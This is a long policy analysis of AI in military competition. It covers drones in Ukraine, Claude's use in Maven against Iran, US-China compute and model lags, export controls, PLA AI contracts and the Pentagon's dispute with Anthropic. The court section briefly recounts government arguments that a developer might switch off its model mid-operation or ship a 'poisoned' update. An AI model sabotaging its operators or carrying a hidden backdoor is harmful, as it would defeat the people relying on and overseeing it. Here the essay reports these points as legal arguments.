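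Every uncrewed system still needs at least one pilot, and some need a whole crew. In January 2026 the chief executive of The Fourth Law, which sells drone autonomy, called the state of swarming, in which drones coordinate with each other, "overstated". The judgment is believable because the company has a commercial interest in saying the opposite.

Larger systems have helped Ukraine too. According to Joshi, American commands have for years combined satellite images, radar, radio signals and Russian phone records into one picture for Ukrainian commanders. He thinks a transformation in warfare is more likely to be found in this kind of support than in guided drones.

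### What the wars say about the four views

Claude's record in Maven gives some support to the view that frontier development decides AI competition. The attack on Iran came no more than about 15 months after Palantir's announcement, and in that time a general-purpose model seems to have sped up target processing considerably, without any new doctrine. But earlier years of work on Maven made this possible, and the armed forces could not strike targets as fast as they could now process them. The Pentagon later replaced Claude after the dispute over contract terms, which suggests that having a good model mattered more than having a particular one.

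Kane and Chaudhry are among those who think adoption decides AI competition. Ukraine's guidance modules fit that view well, since a mediocre model on thousands of drones does more there than an excellent one in a data center. The war in Iran fits less well, because the United States didn't get the political result it wanted even though it had built Maven into its operations more thoroughly than any other frontier AI system.

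Iran's response also shows how a government can resist a country with far better AI. Iran can threaten the world's oil supply with weapons that don't need a frontier model, and it kept fighting after losing its leader on the first day. But these wars don't show whether AI could find a nuclear power's submarines or missile launchers, because nobody tried to use it for that.

None of these wars isolates the effect of a large lead in AI. American forces had much better AI than Iran, but also much better aircraft, satellites and missiles. Russia and Ukraine are more evenly matched, including in AI, and neither side's guided drones have decided the war. A clear test would be a war between two great powers with similar forces, one of which had fielded far better AI, and no such war has happened.

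The pattern of move and countermove in Ukraine might also end if one country's AI could design and test countermeasures much faster than its opponent's, and its factories and soldiers could keep up.

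## Compute, models and fielded systems as measures of who is ahead

No war has yet tested a large lead in AI, so analysts judge who is ahead by comparing chips, test scores and weapons in service. China's position looks very different depending on the measure. In August 2026, Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI sites in China, reached about the size that the world's largest had been two years earlier. China's best models were only about half a year behind America's. The number of autonomous weapons that China's army has in service is not public.

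### Why chips might set the pace

Epoch AI's *Epoch Impact Report 2025* calls compute essential for large training runs and the experiments that lead to further progress. Compute also limits how much work a country can get out of a finished model, however good the model is. If two countries download the same open-weight model and one has ten times as many chips, it can run ten times as many agents to look for software flaws or test drone designs.

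Analysts usually count compute in H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calculates these by dividing the number of low-precision operations a chip can perform per second by the same figure for the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022. According to Epoch AI, the computing power that chipmakers add each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months, after rising roughly sixfold in 2023.

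Capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, while total computing power grew 2.6-fold. Newer chips explain most of the difference. They are better at running agents than their peak speed suggests, partly because they can read their memory faster. The usual measure of computing power, H100-equivalents, leaves memory out, so a country that relies on older chips is probably further behind in capacity to run agents than that measure implies.

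Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the site holds the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, draws 170 megawatts and cost $6.4 billion. In November Epoch AI estimated that it had about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Colossus 2 could therefore run about 14 copies of a model for each one at Horinger, if both sites ran it equally well. Horinger draws about 18% as much power as Epoch AI estimated for Colossus 2 in September, so power explains only part of the gap. These figures imply that Horinger's chips also do less than half as much computing per watt.

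Epoch AI expects Horinger to grow by three quarters, reaching 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. But it also found that the capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued, Horinger would have less than 3% of the largest site's capacity by early 2028. The 7% compares only two sites, so it does not measure China's total compute against America's.

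American companies are also spending far more. According to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026), Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, Google's parent Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Together that is as much as $740 billion, compared with the roughly $410 billion Tom's Hardware reported for the same four companies in 2025. At the 2026 rate, it takes them a little over three days to spend as much as Horinger cost, though some of the money goes to things unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

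They may not be able to keep this up. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the capital spending of these four companies and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to borrow or use up savings, so the American lead in compute depends partly on whether investors continue to support the spending.

### How many months behind

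According to Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, American developers have built every model at the frontier since 2023. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months over that period, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

The US government makes its own estimates through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In spring 2026, CAISI (2026) found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai had released in June, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December, a lag of six months.

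Estimates for hacking alone are similar. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, 2026) placed GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for earlier open-weight models. The latest estimate, from Epoch AI in October, put the next version, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind. A clear trend is hard to see in these numbers, but most of them fit a gap of about half a year.

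CAISI converts test results into a lag in months using item response theory, a statistical method also used in scoring school exams. It estimates an ability score for each model and a difficulty for each task, which puts all the models on a single scale. An extra 400 points on that scale multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so a model that solves a task half the time would solve it about 91% of the time if it scored 400 points higher. The lag is the time from the release of an American model to the release of a Chinese model with about the same score.

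A Chinese model's score rarely matches an earlier American model's exactly, because developers release models only every few weeks or months. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, describes several ways to estimate the lag anyway. Suppose American models score 148 in January and 153 in April, and a Chinese model scores 150 in August. The lag is seven months if we count from the weaker American model, four if we count from the stronger one, and nearly six if we draw a straight line between the two. scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth line. Since the choice of method changes the lag by up to three months in this example, a difference of a month or two between estimates means little.

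The press often gives the gap as a percentage instead, which makes it look much smaller. Stanford University's AI Index put it at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026). The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* cited Bloomberg Intelligence's figure of 6% in June. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-owned China Daily, gave around 3% in October.

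Score gaps between models shrink when a test is easy for all of them. According to CAISI, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and GPT-5.5 scored 100% on a set of high school mathematics problems. On a private CAISI test, in which models rewrite software tools in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Z.ai places GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding, but it did much worse than the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's private test. The private result is more believable because developers can tune a model to public tests or accidentally include the answers in its training data.

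A lag measured in months can also hide a large difference in ability if the best models have just improved sharply. Two American models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that Britain's institute had seen. In July, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared the best American models with Kimi K3, the latest model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. One test used 41 known flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. The best American models used 20 of the flaws on average to run code of their own choosing, the most serious kind of attack, while Kimi K3 did so with none. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, the best American models reached step 28.5 on average and Kimi K3 reached step 17.

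Even so, Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, which may be enough for an attacker who can try many times.

At the doubling rate METR finds for task length, a seven-month lag means the leader's models can complete tasks nearly four times as long. The lag also covers only models that outsiders can test. Anthropic and OpenAI used unreleased models to find weaknesses in internet cryptography, so the gap between laboratories may be longer than the gap between released models, though Chinese developers presumably have unreleased models too.

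### Why the models are closer than the data centers

China's models are closer to America's than the two countries' stocks of chips would suggest, partly because a country's stock is a poor guide to how much compute its leading developers use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that much of the world's AI compute goes to smaller developers and to other kinds of AI, such as systems that recommend videos. America's stock therefore overstates the advantage that Anthropic or OpenAI has over a Chinese competitor, though both American companies have been adding compute faster than the industry as a whole.

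Followers also need less compute because they can learn from the leader. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company filings, job notices and government documents about distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. The review found Chinese organizations using increasingly sophisticated ways to distill American models. Distillation helps a developer follow closely, but the developer still needs chips to run the resulting model for millions of users or thousands of agents. It also does little to help the developer pass the leader, because the follower is learning from a model that already exists.

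Chinese developers also share more with each other. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), from a commission that advises the US Congress on China, reports that most of them publish details of their models and charge much less than American companies. Each can then build on the others' work instead of using scarce compute to rediscover it. The commission thinks the United States could keep its narrow lead in capability and still lose the global contest for users and technical standards.

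Some of the chips behind Chinese models are American, and the US government can most easily take away the ones located outside China.

### Export controls and rented chips

In October 2022, the United States began restricting access to advanced AI chips for all of China, not just its army. The restrictions were this broad because China's policy of military-civil fusion gives the armed forces access to the best commercial AI, as CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* explained at the time. American policy has since tried to limit China's military power by limiting the data centers of companies that mostly serve civilians.

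Huawei cannot replace the missing chips soon because AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, and Chinese companies make little of it. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much of this memory as Huawei in 2026 and gets nearly three times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Together, these estimates suggest that Huawei's output of computing power is about half a percent of Nvidia's. By 2028 the gap in memory should narrow to 11-fold, but Nvidia's advantage per gigabyte should grow to ninefold, so Huawei would still reach only about 1%.

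Smuggling memory would not help Huawei much. Even if it smuggled in ten times as much as it could get at home in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. Huawei's long-term plan is to stack circuits to make up for its less advanced manufacturing, but Epoch AI does not expect the first AI chips built this way before 2030.

Washington could change China's position much faster by allowing it to buy American chips. In January 2026, the Commerce Department began reviewing license applications for chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case instead of presuming denial, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The Federal Register text limits shipments of a product to China and Macau to half the amount shipped to American customers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million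 H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

Chinese companies could also rent chips that they could not import. A data center in Southeast Asia would buy Nvidia chips and sell access to them over the internet. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) names Megaspeed International of Singapore as one company suspected of doing this for Chinese customers. In May, the Commerce Department's export control bureau reminded exporters that they needed a license to supply foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies (BIS, 2026), but a Chinese company could still rent from a data center that somebody else owned.

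Earlier attempts to stop this had failed. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule included some limits on cloud access, but the Trump administration suspended it before it took effect (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). The House passed a bill on remote access in 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. The House later passed a revised version.

The Commerce Department then issued a rule, which took effect on November 19, 2026. Sellers need a license if they know their chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. An H100 has nearly 16,000 units, so the limit is about 760 H100s, or less than 1% of the capacity at Horinger. Operators can't avoid the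 limit by splitting the work among linked data centers.

The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except for American companies that meet certain conditions. Data centers that already provide this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license.

Moonshot usually publishes a major model every six months. It expects that to become 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Going from six to 12 months between releases raises the average age of a company's newest model from three months to six. The slower schedule alone would therefore add about three months to Moonshot's average lag, even if each new model were as close to the frontier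 as before. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, mentions a gap of up to nine months for Chinese models, only slightly more than the eight months CAISI measured in spring.

Enforcement will be difficult. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. The new rule also depends on what a seller knows about its customers' customers.

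If enforcement works, the next two years will be a fair test of how much compute matters. A Chinese lag well beyond a year would support the view that access to chips determines how fast developers progress. If the lag stayed near seven months, learning from the leader would seem to be enough to stay close behind, at least while people still do much of the research.

### Counting weapons

JPMorganChase says the United States is prioritizing the most capable models, while China is concentrating on deploying cheap models at scale that are good enough for most uses. Caixin Global reports that China leads in robots, while American companies attract far more private investment and produced 50 notable models to China's 30. But these are civilian figures, and a country that spreads AI through its factories won't necessarily spread it as well through its army.

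There is less public evidence on Chinese military AI. In its 2019 defense white paper, China's government described intelligent warfare as on the horizon. At a parade in Beijing on September 3, 2025, the People's Liberation Army displayed uncrewed combat aircraft, ground vehicles, boats and large underwater drones. Nobody can tell from a parade how many units have these systems, how much the systems do without a human operator, or whether they work when an enemy jams their signals. China also hasn't fought a major war since 1979, so outsiders have no recent combat record to examine.

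It may still have the greatest potential to field drones in large numbers because it makes so many of the parts. It can supply its own army and withhold parts from others. Steckler reported that at least one American manufacturer finds these parts very expensive to replace.

American fielding is easier to follow, at least through user counts for systems such as GenAI.mil and Maven. The three measures compare as follows:

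| Measure | What it counts | Who leads | What it helps to predict | How it misleads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compute stock | AI chips, adjusted for speed | The United States, by a wide margin | How fast a country can do AI research and how many agents it can run in the next few years | It includes chips that do unrelated work and misses those rented abroad |
| Best model | Test scores of the strongest model | The United States, by about half a year | What people with access can do now, especially in software and hacking | Easy tests hide differences, and a government may not have access to the model |
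| Fielded military systems | Drones, targeting software and other AI that units can use in operations | Ukraine and Russia in cheap drones, probably the United States in targeting software | How the first months of a war might go | It includes systems that don't work well or that units don't know how to use |

### Ranking three countries

The United States, China and Ukraine rank differently on each of the three measures (compute, models and weapons) if we judge models by what a government can obtain and weapons by what its forces have used in war.

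| Ranking by | First | Second | Third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compute inside the country | United States | China | Ukraine |
| Best model the government can openly buy or download | United States | Ukraine | China |
| Uncrewed weapons used in recent combat | Ukraine | United States | China |

Ukraine has no frontier developer and very few AI chips, so it comes last in compute. But it can buy access to American models, while Anthropic and OpenAI do not sell to China. That puts Ukraine ahead of China in the second row, although China would rank second if we counted only domestic models. Ukraine leads in the last row because its forces use uncrewed weapons every day. The United States has used cheap LUCAS attack drones in combat, while China has no comparable experience. China would probably rank higher if we counted drone stocks and the factories to build more.

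Someone who ranks countries by compute assumes that frontier development decides the competition. On this view, Ukraine's drones hardly matter, because the country with the most chips will do the most AI research and eventually have better weapons too. People who expect an AI leader to outgrow its rivals economically can use the same ranking, since robots and automated offices also run on chips.

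Ranking countries by access to models fits the view that AI leadership gives a country power directly, rather than through its armed forces. Ukraine's second place depends on American permission to use the models. Washington could withdraw that permission in an afternoon, as it did for foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, and this gives it influence over Ukraine even if it never does so.

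Those who think military adoption of AI decides who is ahead would look at the weapons Ukraine has used and how quickly its units learn from using them. They would expect a country with fewer chips and weaker domestic models to fight better than a richer one that had never tested its drones against a capable enemy.

People who doubt that any AI lead is decisive between great powers would choose a different measure, such as the number of nuclear weapons that would survive a first strike. The United States and China both have such weapons, but Ukraine has none, which is one reason Russia could invade it.

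These rankings also apply to different periods. Ukraine's drones affect the fighting this week, while a data center that opens today mostly affects what models can do in a year or two. A government that expects a war next year has good reason to worry about drones and training, even if it accepts that chips will matter more in the long run. An intelligence explosion would greatly shorten the time between noticing a rival's new data centers and facing what they produced.

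## Military-civil fusion and commercial contracts

American AI models are about half a year ahead of China's, but that lead helps the US armed forces only if they can get the models and use them as they need. China tries to give its own forces this kind of access through military-civil fusion, its policy of joining civilian and military research, industry and procurement. The Pentagon signs contracts with companies that can turn it down, as Anthropic did in 2026.

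### What military-civil fusion involves

*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), traces the policy's origins to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged state arms makers to produce civilian goods as well. Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007, and Xi Jinping made it a central part of defense policy. Officials now use the term less in public, but they still want the People's Liberation Army (PLA) to draw on civilian technology, and they still want civilian companies to compete with the state-owned firms that have long dominated military contracts.

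The part of military-civil fusion that outsiders can observe looks more like ordinary procurement than the system its name suggests, in which the army can take whatever a Chinese company invents. The PLA publishes tenders, and companies and universities bid for them. According to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, the government has removed some of the rules that kept civilian bidders out and offers subsidies and tax incentives to technology firms that adapt their products for military use.

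Several bodies run the policy. The Communist Party created a central commission under Xi in 2017 to direct it. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees the "Seven Sons of National Defense", universities that work closely with the army. State-owned conglomerates such as China Electronics Technology Group (CETC) build civilian technology into military systems, and provincial governments invest in promising suppliers.

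### Who wins the Chinese army's AI contracts

McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 AI-related award notices that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They used a broad definition of AI that includes drones, simulators, translation software and data systems. The notices list 3,789 bidders, of which 1,560 won at least one contract. The table covers the 338 organizations that won at least two. The number of contracts for state-owned companies is estimated from the study's averages, and the contract values exclude notices without a price.

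| | State-owned companies | Research institutions | Companies that report no state ownership |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Organizations | 40 | 55 | 243 |
| Contracts | About 410 | 423 | 764 |
| Total value | $242.9 million | $43.4 million | $100.8 million |
| Average value | $747,000 | $161,000 | $170,000 |

Newer companies won nearly half of these contracts, but the 40 state-owned companies got more than 60% of the money. CETC alone won 90 contracts. The most successful of the newer companies, the speech-recognition firm iFlytek Digital, won 20.

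McFaul and colleagues also found that the newer companies won 61% of the contracts they bid for, almost the same as the state-owned companies' 63%, and took this as a sign of real competition. This evidence is weak because the notices list only the three best bids, and the calculation covers only organizations that had already won at least twice.

It is also hard to tell how much the policy achieved. Many of the newer suppliers were founded between 2015 and 2017, when Xi was promoting military-civil fusion and China's technology industry was booming. The drone maker Sichuan Tengden is one of the first companies outside state ownership known to have sold the PLA a complete weapon system, but its founder came from a state aircraft design institute and two regional governments invested in it. The policy seems to have given the PLA more suppliers, while the older ones kept the largest contracts.

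The Chinese notices that give a price total $535.5 million over two years, less than the combined $800 million ceiling of the four contracts the Pentagon signed with frontier developers in 2025. But the Chinese total leaves out classified purchases, and the Pentagon doesn't have to spend up to its ceiling. An older CSET study estimated that the two armed forces invested roughly equal amounts in AI.

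These notices stop in December 2024, a month before DeepSeek released R1, so they provide little evidence about whether the army can use China's frontier models. More recent evidence suggests that it can. *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026) summarizes a November report by two committees of the US House of Representatives. According to the committees, the PLA has used DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen in cyber exercises, looked into running several Chinese models on isolated networks, and sought servers that could run such models for a command system. People linked to a military cyber intelligence unit visited the headquarters of Zhipu (also called Z.ai) several times, most recently in August, but nobody has disclosed what they discussed. The committees want new restrictions on Chinese AI, so they have a reason to stress its military links, but purchase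 records are fairly good evidence of what an army wants.

The PLA doesn't need military-civil fusion to use these models, because anyone can download them. A Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents found that Chinese military researchers had also trained their own systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models (AsiaOne, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, 2026). Military-civil fusion would matter much more if Chinese developers stopped publishing their best models, because the PLA would then need the developers' cooperation.

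### The American contracts of 2025

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI in June 2025 and with Anthropic, Google and xAI in July. Each contract reaches the full amount only if the office exercises all its options (Breaking Defense, 2025). The contracts run for two years and pay for prototypes, according to *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts* (Bowden, 2025).

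These contracts are "other transaction" agreements, which Congress allows for research and prototypes. Most federal purchasing rules do not apply to them, so the two sides can negotiate terms that a standard contract would fix in advance. If a prototype works and the company won the first award in a competition, the department can usually move to full production without holding another competition.

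Under this form of contract, what a company may refuse depends on the usage terms. Developers normally attach a usage policy to their models, and Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon was looser than its commercial one. By January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it still barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That month Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract. A company that accepts this clause can object to a use only if it is illegal. Companies can still refuse to sign or renew a contract, and they decide how to train their next models.

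OpenAI announced a new deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reportedly told employees that the "safety layer" in that deal was "safety theater". Amodei runs a competitor to OpenAI. It is unclear how much OpenAI could refuse in practice.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In fall 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

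Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. It also argued that AI enables new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not protect Americans from them.

Pentagon officials thought a supplier should have no veto over military operations. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December that the Pentagon could call the company in real time to ask for an exception. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Anthropic called this a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

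Michael had a point about the exceptions, because a commander can't be expected to call a software company in the middle of an operation. But Anthropic had no technical way to enforce its two restrictions and could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, so it depended on the Pentagon to keep its word.

On February 24, 2026, Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". Otherwise the department would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

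Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day at 3:47 p.m., before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and gave departments like the Pentagon six months to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the armed forces could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on March 3, supported by a four-page memo from Michael. On March 4 Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

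### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on March 26, as Anthropic (2026) noted in its brief in the other case. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend them on April 8. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military technology during a war, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

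On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, which the First Amendment forbids, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. The 2010 law in her case defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a system. Michael had warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation, but the evidence showed that the company could not access, change or shut down a model after delivering it. The government then argued that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" update, but conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin also said that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

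On September 25 the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon in a case under a broader law, passed in 2018, which covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority considered Anthropic's motives irrelevant. Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever. The majority also found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

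Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress meant deliberate subversion and deception, not a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The majority is right that a developer keeps some influence over later versions of its model. But so do Google, OpenAI and xAI, so the same reasoning would let the Pentagon designate almost any AI supplier it disagreed with. Anthropic made a similar argument on October 13, when it petitioned the full court to rehear the case and said the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

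As of November 20, the full D.C. Circuit had not decided whether to rehear the case, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it probably would. The D.C. Circuit has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. In the California case, Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). The 2018 law still keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems, but for now Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's other business, including ordinary commercial work with defense contractors.

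### How the two arrangements compare

The Pentagon has access to better models than the PLA does, even without Claude, mainly because American developers build better models. No purchasing policy in Beijing can change that. When one company refuses to sell to the Pentagon, the loss is the gap between that company's models and the best ones the Pentagon can still buy. If the refusing company is two months ahead of its American competitors, and they are four months ahead of China's developers, the Pentagon gives up two months of a six-month lead. But if the refusing company were eight months ahead of its American competitors and only six months ahead of China's developers, the PLA could download a better model than the Pentagon could buy.

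The first case looks closer to the situation in 2026. According to Vincent, Michael told reporters that the leading model changes every month, or perhaps every week. Hacking may be an exception. In April, while Claude was officially a security risk, White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on Mythos. That suggests they didn't think another company's model could fully replace Mythos.

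It is harder to say which arrangement is faster. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul) reviews thousands of PLA requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024, which sought AI for all kinds of warfare. Many set short deadlines, which let the army test ideas quickly and cheaply. But a short deadline for a prototype doesn't show how soon ordinary units get a working system. The PLA can also download an open-weight model on the day of its release, without negotiating with anyone, while the Pentagon has needed about 200 days to bring in a new supplier. Chinese units still need secure servers and people to install the model, and there are no public figures for how long that takes.

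In a crisis, an American supplier has less power than Michael suggested in his memo. Anthropic couldn't have turned Claude off during an operation, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The government ended the relationship, a day before it attacked Iran. A company can still withhold its next model. This does little harm in a war that lasts weeks, but over a year the armed forces would fall well behind unless another company sold them something as good.

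Chinese developers can't take back models they have published either. No Chinese company has publicly refused the army the way Anthropic refused the Pentagon, but a refusal might never become public. Chinese law requires organizations to assist the state's intelligence work, and a company that objected could not count on an independent court to protect it. That probably makes Chinese suppliers more dependable for their government. It also means few people outside the party and the army could stop those institutions from using AI for mass surveillance or poorly controlled weapons.

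The United States has more checks on how its armed forces use AI, but the dispute with Anthropic showed that some are weak. A company's restrictions work only if the Pentagon agrees to them and then obeys them without outside monitoring. Lin's ruling limits how the government may punish a company for criticizing it, but doesn't require the government to accept the company's terms. Under "all lawful uses" terms, the law is the only protection, and it helps little where Congress has not yet dealt with what AI can do.

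### When a company objects

Supporters of the Pentagon argue that a country can't base its defense on suppliers that may refuse. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. But he argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a supplier that "reserves control over lawful military uses" of an essential system creates uncertainty for commanders. At the appeals hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer answered that the Pentagon could just buy a different model, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). This answer is good only while the Pentagon can buy another model of similar quality.

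A broader reply is that American models are good because independent companies build them. The Pentagon's own laboratories built models that never attracted many users. Similarly, China's best models come from commercial developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, while CETC and the other state conglomerates win the largest military contracts. Commercial developers can also earn far more from civilian customers than from the military. Anthropic's Pentagon contract was worth at most $200 million over two years, but the company told the court that the government's wider measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026 alone.

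This reply is more convincing about who should build the models than about who should decide how the armed forces use them, since Google, OpenAI and xAI are also independent and have kept supplying the Pentagon. It leaves out how researchers might react. Anthropic said that giving up its limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded", and employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting it. If many of the best researchers feel the same way, a government that overrides such limits might get today's model but lose some of the people who would have built the next one, though nobody has measured how many would leave.

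The Pentagon could break with Anthropic because three other American companies had models nearly as good. If AI research accelerates and one developer pulls far ahead, an objection from that developer would leave the government with a much harder choice. It could accept the company's terms, use a clearly worse model, or try to force the company to cooperate, as Hegseth threatened to do in February.

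## Whether states should take control of frontier developers

If frontier development decides the competition, a government that can't rely on its country's developers doesn't fully hold the lead they have built. Several people have therefore proposed that the US government take control of its developers, through measures ranging from a contract clause to full ownership.

| Form of control | Real or proposed example | What the developer can still decide |
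| --- | --- | --- |
| Contract terms | The Pentagon's "any lawful use" clause | Whether to sign, and everything outside the contract |
| Security requirements | Protocols against model theft, which President Trump ordered in June 2026 | What to build and whom to serve |
| Compulsion | Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act | Probably how to train its next model |
| Public shareholding | Senator Bernie Sanders's plan for half of the stock | Anything the public's directors don't block |
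| Joint government project | The program that a congressional commission proposed in 2024 | How to do the work |
| Full ownership | The journalist Spencer Ackerman's call to seize the companies | Nothing, though its staff can quit |

### Contracts, security rules and compulsion

A contract clause binds only companies that want the contract. Trump tried to penalize refusal in a June 2026 memorandum. He directed agency heads to end contracts with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" contrary to his policy, and allowed agency heads to waive this for at most a year, according to *Small Wars Journal*. This is a mild threat to some developers. Government work brought in only about 1% of Anthropic's revenue, according to Herbst (2026) in *The Charter*.

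In the same memorandum, Trump told Hegseth and the head of the NSA to work out ways to protect frontier models from theft and copying. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster* reported that they were to do this with "willing private-sector companies". A developer can therefore decline the precautions if it thinks they would slow it down too much. A stricter government could require them of any company building a frontier model.

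The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, goes further because a company can't simply refuse. Some of its powers are better established than others, as the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*. The government regularly uses the Act to put its own orders ahead of other customers'. The president can also force a company to accept a contract, and can allocate goods and services on conditions he considers necessary for national defense. The government used this allocation power to ration aluminum and copper in the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic. It has rarely used the power otherwise, so the power's limits are unclear.

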